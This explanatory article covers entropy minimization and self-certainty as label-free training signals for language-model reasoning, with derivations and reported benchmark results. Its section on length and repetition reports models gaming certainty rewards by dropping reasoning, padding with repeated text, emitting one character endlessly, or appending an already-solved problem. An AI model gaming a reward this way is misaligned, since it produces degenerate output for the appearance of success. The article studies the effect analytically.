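# Entropy minimization as the only training signal for language-model reasoning

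## What does it mean to train a model only to be more certain?

Entropy minimization is a way of training a language model without giving it correct answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads that probability. The training narrows this spread. Researchers have used the technique on image classifiers and similar systems since at least 2004, usually to supplement other training. In May 2025, two groups reported that using it as the only training signal improves language models' reasoning.

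In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models only to minimize entropy. They reported mathematics and coding scores comparable to those of standard reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled problems. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used low entropy as the sole reward and reported gains on mathematics and science questions for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models.

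The result surprised people partly because a model that trains on its own outputs receives no new facts. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information that the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) had already addressed this puzzle in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They favour the explanation that a model holds "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling retrieves unreliably, and that self-training makes this knowledge easier to reach without adding to it. The result also went against the common practice in reinforcement learning of adding a bonus for high entropy so that the learner keeps exploring. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this practice comes from settings such as robot simulation, where the learner, unlike a pretrained language model, starts from scratch.

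### Logits, sampling and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 150,000 tokens in the Qwen2.5 models). The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore produce different responses.

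Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and makes the most probable token more likely. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the first above 0.99. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches 0, always takes the most probable token.

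Entropy puts a number on the spread:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. For (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, and they add up to about 1.03 nats. An even split would give the maximum for three options, log 3 or about 1.10 nats, so this is close to the maximum. For (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the entropy is about 0.39 nats, and it is zero when one token has all the probability.

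The entropy formula contains no term for correctness and does not depend on which token is most probable. The entropy is 0.39 nats whether the token with probability 0.9 continues a sound argument or a mistaken one. Any improvement in accuracy must therefore come from a connection between certainty and correctness that the model already has.

Lowering the temperature reduces entropy during sampling without changing the model's parameters. Training to minimize entropy changes the parameters, so it also affects the probabilities the model computes for questions it has not yet seen.

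### Where the method fits in training

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which is good at continuing similar text but not necessarily at following a user's instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model further on instructions paired with good responses. A base model that has had this sort of further training is called an instruct model. The experiments on entropy use both kinds, and their starting points differ because a base model can lose marks simply by failing to present its answer as the test requires.

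Reinforcement learning usually comes later. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program compares the model's final answer with the known correct answer or runs the model's code against tests. A response that passes gets a fixed reward, and any other gets nothing.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model generates a group of responses, 64 in that paper and 4 in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues. The algorithm scores each response, then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's "advantage". Each update raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The algorithm also penalizes large departures from a reference copy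 of the model.

If one response in a group of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right response therefore has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that question. A similar method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the same example, its advantages are 1 for the right response and about −0.33 for each wrong one.

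The reward in this procedure can be a measure of the model's own certainty instead of a check against an answer key. The same algorithm then reinforces the responses in the group with above-average certainty. Such a measure is an intrinsic reward, meaning it is computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities.

### How the experiments measure accuracy

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct. One sample per question gives a noisy estimate, especially on a short test, so researchers often sample k responses to each question and report the fraction that are correct. This fraction, called avg@k, estimates pass@1 with less noise.

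Pass@k is a different quantity: the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplies the standard estimator. If c of n sampled responses are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct responses out of 8, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The more obvious calculation, which takes the success rate of 0.25 and computes 1 − 0.75⁴, gives 0.68, and on average it comes out too low.

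Researchers use pass@k with a large k to test whether the model's distribution contains any correct line of reasoning, and *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) justifies the measure this way. A high pass@k is weaker evidence of correct reasoning when the answers are easy to guess. On multiple-choice questions with four options, for example, blind guessing has a pass@8 of about 0.90.

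The mathematics tests range from easy to hard. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH500 is a random sample of 500 problems from a larger set of competition mathematics. AMC contains problems from an American high-school competition (83 in the version Prabhudesai and colleagues use), and AIME is the invitational exam for that competition's top scorers. Minerva contains university-level quantitative questions, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems. GPQA contains doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For coding, LeetCode has interview-style programming exercises, LiveCodeBench regularly adds new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training, and SciCode requires programs that solve scientific research problems.

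AIME has only 30 problems a year, so with one response per problem, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

### Earlier uses in classification

The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples have labels. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio observed that unlabelled examples don't help train an ordinary probabilistic classifier unless its designer assumes some relation between the inputs and the labels. They assumed that the classes are well separated, so a good classifier should rarely be uncertain. They maximized the usual fit to the labelled examples minus λ times the average entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled ones, where λ sets the weight of the assumption.

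An early test of entropy minimization used artificial data, two clouds of points in 50 dimensions, at many sample sizes and degrees of overlap. The average error was 14.9 per cent for a classifier that ignored the unlabelled points, 14.1 per cent for one trained with the entropy term, and 10.4 per cent for one that had every label. Most of the benefit came when the classes overlapped little.

In another experiment, they deliberately violated the assumption by placing the true boundary through the middle of each cloud. The entropy term did no damage because cross-validation on the labelled examples set λ close to zero. That safeguard depended on labels, and an entropy-only objective has no labelled term to fall back on.

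Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, came much closer to the later work. They took trained image classifiers, showed them different kinds of images, such as blurred or noisy ones, and adjusted each classifier to lower the entropy of its predictions, without using labels. Two restrictions kept this from failing immediately. The method changed only the scales and shifts in the network's normalization layers, which are less than 1 per cent of the parameters. It also worked on batches of images, because the entropy for a single image can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the class that is already most likely.

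Tent reduced the error on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, to 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for a method that only recomputed the normalization statistics. It also helped a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers to read handwritten digits, cutting the error from 18.2 to 10.0 per cent after one pass through the data. But it made a classifier trained on handwritten digits worse at reading house numbers, raising the error from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a later survey of the field, cites a finding that adapting on high-entropy examples can hurt performance, and warns that errors may accumulate as adaptation continues.

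### Confidence, correctness and sharpening

Tent and the language-model methods rely on the same assumption as Grandvalet and Bengio's classifier, that confident predictions are more often right. Agarwal and colleagues add the condition that the model must already be reasonably capable at the task. They also looked for a task where the assumption would fail, and chose predicting an individual's value judgements from other statements about that person. The various forms of entropy minimization barely changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score, which went from 65.9 per cent before training to between 66.0 and 66.3 per cent after.

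The assumption requires only that a model's more confident answers be right more often than its less confident ones. This is weaker than calibration, which requires, for example, that answers given with 90 per cent confidence be right 90 per cent of the time, so an overconfident model can still satisfy the assumption.

There is direct evidence for language models too. Huang and colleagues sampled responses to MATH problems from Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and found that the model assigned noticeably higher probability to correct responses than to incorrect ones. But they pooled responses to many questions, so some of the gap may arise because easy questions tend to get responses that are both probable and correct. An algorithm like GRPO needs correct responses to be more probable than incorrect responses to the same question, which is a stricter requirement.

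Huang and colleagues call the underlying process sharpening. It moves probability towards responses the model already favours, without adding new ones. In their formal definition, a score computed from the base model alone measures how certain that model is of a response, and a fully sharpened model returns the highest-scoring response. The simplest such score is the log-probability of the whole response.

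Greedy decoding only approximates finding the most probable response, because it commits to one token at a time. For example, a response might start with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (probability 0.4), where A leads to two equally likely endings and B leads to only one. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a response with probability 0.3, although the response starting with B has probability 0.4. Finding the most probable response is intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. Because of this difference, a model could improve without new information.

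The effect of sharpening on accuracy depends on how often the model's most probable response is correct. For example, a model might face two questions, each with three possible responses at probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most probable response is correct for the first question, and the second most probable is correct for the second. Average pass@1 is 0.40. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its most probable response, so it always answers the first question correctly and never the second. Average pass@1 rises to 0.50, but average pass@8 falls from 0.97 to 0.50 because the model can no longer produce the correct response to the second question. With a third question like the second, sharpening would also lower average pass@1, from 0.37 to 0.33.

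## How is entropy turned into a training objective?

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so training can use entropy as a loss and lower it by gradient descent. Alternatively, training can score each finished response for certainty and use the score as the reward in a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both approaches aim to lower entropy, but they can push the same token's probability in opposite directions.

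### The gradient at a single position

Raising one logit changes every probability, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The derivative of pⱼ with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when j = i, and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. Differentiating H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ then gives

∂H/∂zᵢ = −Σⱼ (log pⱼ + 1) ∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H)

The "+ 1" drops out because the changes in the probabilities add up to zero.

For the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the entropy is 1.03 nats, and its derivatives with respect to the three logits are −0.168, 0.052 and 0.116. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so the first logit rises and the other two fall. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17, and the entropy falls to 0.98 nats.

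A descent step raises a token's logit if the token's probability exceeds e^(−H), which is 0.36 in this example. More than one token can pass that threshold. In the distribution (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the threshold is 0.39, so the step raises the first two logits equally. Those two tokens gain probability from the third but remain tied.

In EM-INF, Agarwal and colleagues apply this gradient to the logits during decoding, without changing the parameters. (Their appendix prints the gradient without the minus sign but adds it to the logits, so the step still lowers entropy.) Training backpropagates the gradient from the logits to the parameters and updates those instead. Because the same parameters produce the logits at every position and for every question, a step that lowers the entropy of one distribution also changes others.

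### Entropy as a loss

EM-FT, the fine-tuning method of Agarwal and colleagues, starts with an unlabelled question. The model writes a response, and the software computes the entropy of the whole next-token distribution at each position. If yₜ is the token at position t and cₜ is everything before it, including the question, the entropy at that position is Hₜ = H(π(· | cₜ)), where π is the model. The loss for N sampled responses is

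L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ Hₜ

with the inner sum running over the positions in response i. The main experiments use N = 1. The software differentiates this loss, updates the parameters and samples new responses from the updated model.

EM-FT resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own text, but supervised fine-tuning would raise the probability of every token in that text. EM-FT uses the text only as context, and at each position it shifts probability toward tokens that are already likely. If the model sampled an unlikely token, an EM-FT step makes that token even less likely.

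*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same loss with far less data. The loss averages the entropy over the generated tokens instead of summing it, and training runs for 10 steps on one question. The learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times that of Agarwal and colleagues. The batch size is 64 and the sampling temperature is 0.5.

The loss doesn't require a correct answer to the question, but the procedure for choosing the question does. For each candidate question, the procedure samples several responses, checks which are correct and computes the variance of the results. If a fraction a of the responses is correct, the variance is a(1 − a), which is largest at a = 1/2, so the procedure selects questions that the model gets right about half the time. One question that met this criterion asks what wind speed would produce a given pressure on a sail.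 The dataset gives the answer as 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct value is about 12.7. Because the loss doesn't use the answer, such an error could affect only which question is selected.

### Certainty as a reward

EM-RL, also from Agarwal and colleagues, samples four responses to each question and scores each one. It has two versions with different rewards:

EM-RL-sequence: r(y) = log π(y) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | cₜ)

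EM-RL-token: r(y) = −Σₜ Hₜ

The first is the log-probability of the response the model wrote. The second is the sum of the negative entropies of the model's next-token distributions at each step of that response.

The algorithm then subtracts the RLOO baseline, the mean reward of the other three responses, from each response's reward. If four responses have log-probabilities of −40, −50, −60 and −70, their advantages are 20, 6.7, −6.7 and −20. Although the rewards came from the model, the update treats them as fixed numbers and does not differentiate them.

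To keep the trained model, π, close to the original model, π_ref, training subtracts β times KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ/Qⱼ), is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. KL(π‖π_ref) contains the entropy of π with a negative sign, so the penalty cancels a fraction β of the reward for low entropy. With β = 0.001, as in EM-RL, 99.9 per cent of that reward remains.

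Prabhudesai and colleagues call their method RENT. Its reward is the average negative entropy per token, for a response of T tokens:

r(y) = −(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

They optimize it with GRPO. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, also use GRPO, but their method, Intuitor, has a different reward, which they call self-certainty:

r(y) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ π(· | cₜ))

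Here U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The further the model's distribution is from uniform, the higher the score. In the main experiments, the model writes seven responses to each of 128 problems per update, and β is 0.005.

The strength of the penalty, β, affects Intuitor's results more on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are unlike those used in training, than on MATH500. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with values of β from 0 to 0.01, its MATH500 score stayed between 59.8 and 61.8 per cent. Its LiveCodeBench score ranged from 8.1 per cent with no penalty to 15.3 per cent at a β of 0.005.

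| Method | Quantity at each position | Combined over tokens by | Used as |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-FT | entropy | sum | loss |
| One-shot EM | entropy | average | loss |
| EM-RL-sequence | log-probability of the chosen token | sum | reward, with RLOO baseline |
| EM-RL-token | negative entropy | sum | reward, with RLOO baseline |
| RENT | negative entropy | average | reward, with GRPO |
| Intuitor | KL divergence from uniform | average | reward, with GRPO |

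When GRPO uses a certainty score as the reward, nearly every question produces an update, including questions that the model always answers wrongly, because certainty scores, unlike verifiable rewards, almost never tie. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the differences. Four responses with average entropies of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 nats get the same advantages as four with 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. RLOO preserves the scale, so groups with nearly equal scores have little influence.

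### In what sense is there no reward?

EM-FT and one-shot EM minimize a loss and use no reward. EM-RL, RENT and Intuitor use a reward in the technical sense, and they run the same algorithms as training with verifiable rewards. But the reward is intrinsic, so nothing outside the model judges the response. Zhao and colleagues call this approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses the broader term "unsupervised RLVR" and separates methods with intrinsic rewards from methods with external ones.

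Information about correctness can still enter training from outside the objective. Gao and colleagues need it to choose their training question. Agarwal and colleagues use accuracy on a validation set to decide when to end each run, and they ended EM-FT after 40 steps and EM-RL after 100. Entropy alone doesn't show when to stop, because it can keep falling after accuracy has peaked. People also choose the questions and the accompanying instructions. When Zhao and colleagues moved to models with 7 billion or more parameters, their original settings failed, so they simplified the system prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses per problem.

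### Token-level and trajectory-level entropy

The rewards of EM-RL-sequence and EM-RL-token look different, but they estimate the same quantity. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. At any given position, the average of −log π(yₜ | cₜ) over the possible next tokens is, by definition, Hₜ. Adding up the positions gives the chain rule for entropy:

E[−log π(y)] = E[Σₜ Hₜ]

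where E is the average over responses sampled from the model.

In the earlier greedy decoding example, token A (probability 0.6) leads to two equally likely endings and token B (probability 0.4) leads to only one. −log π(y) is 1.20 nats for each response that starts with A and 0.92 for the one that starts with B. The token-level entropies sum to 1.37 nats for each A response, because both steps involve uncertainty, and 0.67 for the B response. Weighted by probability, both measures average 1.09 nats.

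The scores of individual responses can differ much more than this. If a response consists of a single token drawn from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the sequence reward is −0.11 for the first token and −3.00 for either of the others, so training reinforces the first. The token-level reward is −0.39 whichever token the model draws, because it depends only on the distribution, so every advantage is zero and EM-RL-token provides no training signal.

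Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the sequence reward suits shorter problems, where a few approaches are plausible, and that the token reward suits long reasoning chains, where certainty at every step keeps the model on track. But since the two entropies have the same expectation, fully minimizing either would leave the model with one response to each question. Any practical difference between them must come from the path training takes and from noise in the estimates.

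### Two parts of one gradient

The expected token-level entropy depends on the parameters in two ways. A change in the parameters alters the entropy at each position of a given response, and it also alters how often the model produces that response. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

∇E[Σₜ Hₜ] = E[Σₜ ∇Hₜ] + E[(Σₜ Hₜ) ∇log π(y)]

EM-FT uses only the first term, treating the sampled text as fixed and sharpening the next-token distributions along it. EM-RL-token uses only the second, with the sign reversed because it maximizes negative entropy, and so makes responses with low total entropy more frequent. The entropy at a position depends only on the tokens before it, so the choice of a token can affect entropy only at later positions. On average, EM-RL-token therefore reinforces a token according to how low the entropy is at those later positions.

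The two terms can conflict, as the example with A and B shows. The first term's derivative with respect to A's logit is −0.097, so EM-FT raises the probability of A, which is already the more likely first token and the one greedy decoding would pick. The second term's derivative is +0.166 because A leads to a further uncertain choice, so EM-RL-token lowers the probability of A and moves towards B, which begins the most probable complete response. The two derivatives add up to +0.069, so descent on the full gradient also lowers the probability of A.

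EM-RL-sequence follows the full gradient. Its reward also depends on the parameters, but the term it leaves out, E[∇log π(y)], is always zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. In the example, its expected update lowers A's logit in proportion to the same 0.069. This equivalence holds for averages over many samples from the current model, before the KL penalty. With four responses per question, the estimates are noisy.

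This distinction also limits a theoretical result. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes self-certainty, token-level entropy and trajectory-level entropy as partially equivalent rewards, because training on any of them lowers the model's entropy. Its proofs for self-certainty and trajectory-level entropy assume a simplified model with separate, freely adjustable logits for every context. The self-certainty proof differentiates the score with respect to the logits, as EM-FT does with entropy, whereas Intuitor treats the score as a fixed reward. In the one-token example, self-certainty is the same for every response, so Intuitor's expected update would be zero while the update in the proof would not.

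Zhao and colleagues tested self-certainty as both a loss and a reward. When they used it directly as a loss, certainty rose quickly and accuracy improved at first, but the model later collapsed. Training remained stable when they used it as a reward. They attribute the difference to the reward acting as a relative weight within each group, which gives the model less scope to inflate its certainty directly.

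### How self-certainty differs from entropy

Entropy is itself a measure of distance from the uniform distribution. If the vocabulary has V tokens, then

KL(π‖U) = log V − H(π)

so minimizing entropy is the same as maximizing KL(π‖U). Self-certainty reverses the order of the two distributions:

KL(U‖π) = −log V − (1/V) Σⱼ log pⱼ

In the entropy formula, each token contributes −pⱼ log pⱼ, which shrinks to zero as the token becomes very unlikely. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, so a token's contribution grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Most of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary are very unlikely at any given position. Self-certainty therefore depends mainly on how low their probabilities are, and much less on how the model divides probability among the few plausible tokens.

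The two measures can rank distributions in opposite orders of certainty. With a vocabulary of three tokens, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39 nats and a self-certainty of 0.93. The distribution (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) has a higher entropy, 0.70 nats, because the probability is split almost evenly between two tokens. But its self-certainty is also higher, at 1.67, because the third token has almost no probability.

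The gradients differ similarly. The derivative of self-certainty, KL(U‖π), with respect to the logit zᵢ is pᵢ − 1/V, so maximizing it directly raises the logit of every token with more than the average probability. Minimizing entropy raises only the logits of tokens with probability above e^(−H). Suppose three tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000 have nearly all the probability, split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A step on self-certainty raises all three logits, the first by the most, while a step on entropy raises only the first. Both steps increase the first token's share, but self-certainty also pushes down the long tail of improbable tokens.

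Zhao and colleagues and Prabhudesai and colleagues both call self-certainty "mode-seeking" and entropy "mode-covering", which reverses the usual meaning of these terms. The terms come from fitting a model to a target distribution by minimizing a divergence. Minimizing KL(target‖model) heavily penalizes the model for missing any region where the target has probability, so the model spreads out to cover all the target's peaks, or modes. Minimizing KL(model‖target) allows the model to settle on one peak. Self-certainty has the model in the second position, which is the mode-covering order.

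Neither label fits this training well, because the target is uniform and has no peaks, and because the training maximizes the divergence. The objectives' behaviour at the extremes is a better guide. Entropy minimization maximizes KL(π‖U), which reaches its maximum, log V, only when one token has all the probability. Self-certainty maximizes KL(U‖π), which can grow without limit while two tokens keep nearly half the probability each, as long as some other token's probability approaches zero. If either objective inherently requires a single mode, it is therefore entropy minimization, and an argument for self-certainty has to rest on experiments rather than the name.

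### Length and repetition

Log-probabilities and negative entropies are never positive, so if a reward sums either one over the tokens in a response, every extra token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. A response of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats scores −30 under EM-RL-token, while one of 200 tokens with an average of 0.2 nats scores −40. The shorter response scores higher even though the model was less certain on average. A model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out reasoning.

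When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B using GRPO, with the log-probability of the whole response as the reward, response length and accuracy both fell sharply.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes this penalty. In the example, the scores become −0.3 and −0.2, so the longer response scores higher. But the average also improves whenever the model adds tokens that are more predictable than the current average. Repeated text is easy to predict, so an averaged reward can favour padding that adds nothing to the answer. If the 100-token response continues with 300 tokens of repeated text at 0.01 nats each, its average entropy falls from 0.3 to 0.08 nats. The same repetition would lower the summed reward from −30 to −33.

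The experiments agree with the arithmetic here too. With the averaged log-probability as the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer and longer responses, and its accuracy declined. With negative entropy as the reward, the same model ended up producing a single character over and over, whatever the question. (The formula printed for that experiment has the sign of positive entropy, but the text describes a negative-entropy reward, and endless repetition of one character is a low-entropy outcome.)

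Self-certainty is also an average, and predictable text scores highly on it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that it is less biased towards long responses than entropy or perplexity, a related measure of predictability. But in one test they scored responses with a frozen copy of the original model, and the model in training learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This did not happen when the scores came from the current model. Padding can therefore raise a model's score, but whether the model learns to pad depends on the rest of the training.

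These incentives change when entropy is a loss, because EM-FT does not compare responses and so cannot directly reinforce one for being short. Summing the entropies only gives long responses more influence on the update. Response length can still change indirectly, for example if an update makes the model more certain about whether to stop or continue.

Averaging also weights every token equally, from the opening sentence to the final answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy correlated most strongly with confidence in the last few tokens and only weakly with confidence in the early ones, so much of what RENT rewards may have little to do with correctness.

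### Certainty about the final answer

A related group of methods measures agreement between final answers and ignores differences in wording. Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), minimizes semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of responses with the same meaning. If five of eight responses give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 20, the groups have shares of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. Each response's reward is its group's share, so training shifts probability towards the most common answer. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses majority voting instead, so each response with the answer 12 gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. Neither reward depends on a response's length or how predictable its wording is, so padding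 a response does not raise its reward. But both methods need a way to tell when two responses give the same answer, which is simple for a number and much harder for a computer program.

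## What gains have been reported in mathematics and coding?

Reported changes in benchmark scores range from small losses to a gain of 71 percentage points. They depend more on the starting model than on the measure of certainty used in training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, for example, the same ten steps of entropy minimization raised one model's average score by 21.9 points and lowered another's by 4.8.

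### Training on 60,000 unlabelled problems

Agarwal and colleagues used the same 35,000 mathematics problems and 25,000 programming problems for every method, but gave the labels only to supervised fine-tuning, RLOO and GRPO. The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a collection that ranges from high-school exercises to olympiad problems. The scores below are pass@1, in per cent.

| Test | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | RLOO | GRPO | EM-FT | EM-RL-sequence | EM-RL-token |
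|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 43.8 | 48.2 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| AMC | 31.3 | 30.2 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| AIME | 15.6 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 21.1 | 14.4 | 21.1 | 18.9 |
| Minerva | 14.7 | 17.6 | 31.2 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 22.4 | 34.2 | 35.9 | 34.4 | 35.6 | 35.9 |
| **Maths average** | 24.9 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
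| LeetCode | 26.1 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 25.0 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 18.4 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 25.8 | 17.2 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| **Coding average** | 22.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |

EM-RL-token raised the mathematics average by 18.0 points, compared with 19.0 for RLOO and 17.2 for GRPO. The tests have too few problems to rank these three methods. AMC has 83 problems and AIME has 90, covering three years of the exam, yet each test counts for a fifth of the average. If the test problems are a random sample of similar problems, each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Sampling error could easily explain a one-point difference between methods, but it can't explain an 18-point gain. On AMC, for example, EM-RL-token solved one more problem than GRPO.

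EM-FT, which sampled one response per problem instead of four, gained 15.3 points in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation of the reinforcement-learning methods. Supervised fine-tuning used as little computation as EM-FT but gained only 0.8 points in mathematics and lost 4 in coding, so reinforcement learning with labels is the stronger baseline. Agarwal and colleagues expect labelled training to scale better, so the near-tie between entropy minimization and reinforcement learning with labels may not hold with more data or longer training.

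The paper's results table lists the starting model as "Qwen2.5-7b", but the text describes two other models. The mathematics experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized for mathematics. The coding experiments started from Eurus-2-7B-SFT, which is the same model further fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning. The starting score of 43.8 on MATH500 also fits the specialized model better, since Gao and colleagues measured 53.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 59.8 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The mathematics and coding scores therefore come from different starting models, and the extra fine-tuning may be one reason the coding gains were smaller.

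In coding, EM-RL-token gained 4.7 points, compared with 3.1 for GRPO and 5.2 for RLOO. The standard error of each coding average is about 1.9 points, so chance could explain much of these gains.

EM-FT barely changed the coding average. Its LeetCode score rose by 2.2 points, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 18.4 to 17.2. EM-FT's reported average gain of 8 points across mathematics and coding therefore comes almost entirely from mathematics. With a KL penalty, EM-FT scored 13.7 on LiveCodeBench using one response per problem and 16.8 using four. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that LiveCodeBench's newer problems may be too different from the pretraining data. That can't be the whole explanation, because EM-RL-token raised the same model's score on the same problems to 24.5.

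Rewarding agreement between final answers had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Agarwal and colleagues set the reward to the share of the four responses that gave the same answer, the model's mathematics average reached 40.7. EMPO, the semantic-entropy method from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, raised the model's score from 33.7 to 51.6 per cent on the mathematics tests chosen for that paper.

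### One problem and ten steps

Gao and colleagues obtained a larger gain from the same model with one training question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 53.0 to 78.8 per cent after ten updates. They also tested the model on Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC problems from 2023, logic puzzles and the programming exercises in MBPP. All the scores are avg@8.

The average over all six tests rose from 29.2 to 51.1, a gain of 21.9 points. The paper's table lists the gain as 24.9, apparently an arithmetic error. The text gives 24.7, which is the average gain for the four mathematics tests alone.

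Gao and colleagues compared this result with seven models trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The best of them, OpenReasoner-Zero-7B, also averaged 51.1, after more than 600 steps on 129,000 problems. The others averaged between 44.8 and 49.3. But several of these models scored very poorly on the logic puzzles, which lowered their six-test averages. On the four mathematics tests, the one-shot model averaged 56.0 and the best of the others, Prime-Zero-7B, averaged 55.9. That 0.1-point lead depends on the AMC problems, where the one-shot model scored 70.3 and none of the others exceeded 62.7.

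The same procedure improved other starting models much less. In the table below, "many-question" means entropy minimization on a larger set of problems.

| Starting model | MATH500 before | MATH500 after one-shot | Six-test average before | After one-shot | After many-question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.0 | 78.8 | 29.2 | 51.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 67.4 | 37.3 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
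| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 42.6 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.0 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 47.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.8 | 73.0 | 49.3 | 44.5 | 48.2 |

The largest gain went to the model with the lowest starting average, and it brought that model roughly to where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stood without any entropy training. SimpleRL-Zoo, which had already been through reinforcement learning, lost 4.8 points. Llama's small average gain came mainly from the AMC problems, where it rose by 12.2 points, while its MATH500 score fell by 6.4. (The paper's text gives different averages for some of these models. It puts Qwen2.5-7B at 37.3 after training, for example, which in the table is its score before training.)

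Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the main result of 51.1 after training on one question, but only 43.0 after training on many. Gao and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily after step 3 with one question and kept fluctuating with many. They suggest that using a single question makes the optimization more stable. If so, the advantage comes from more stable updates, and the question need not teach the model any mathematics.

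### Training on the test questions

Prabhudesai and colleagues applied RENT to six instruct models. Except on GSM8K, they trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 0.110 to 0.270, or from about three of the 30 problems to about eight. As a control, they also trained each model with a reward only for correct formatting.

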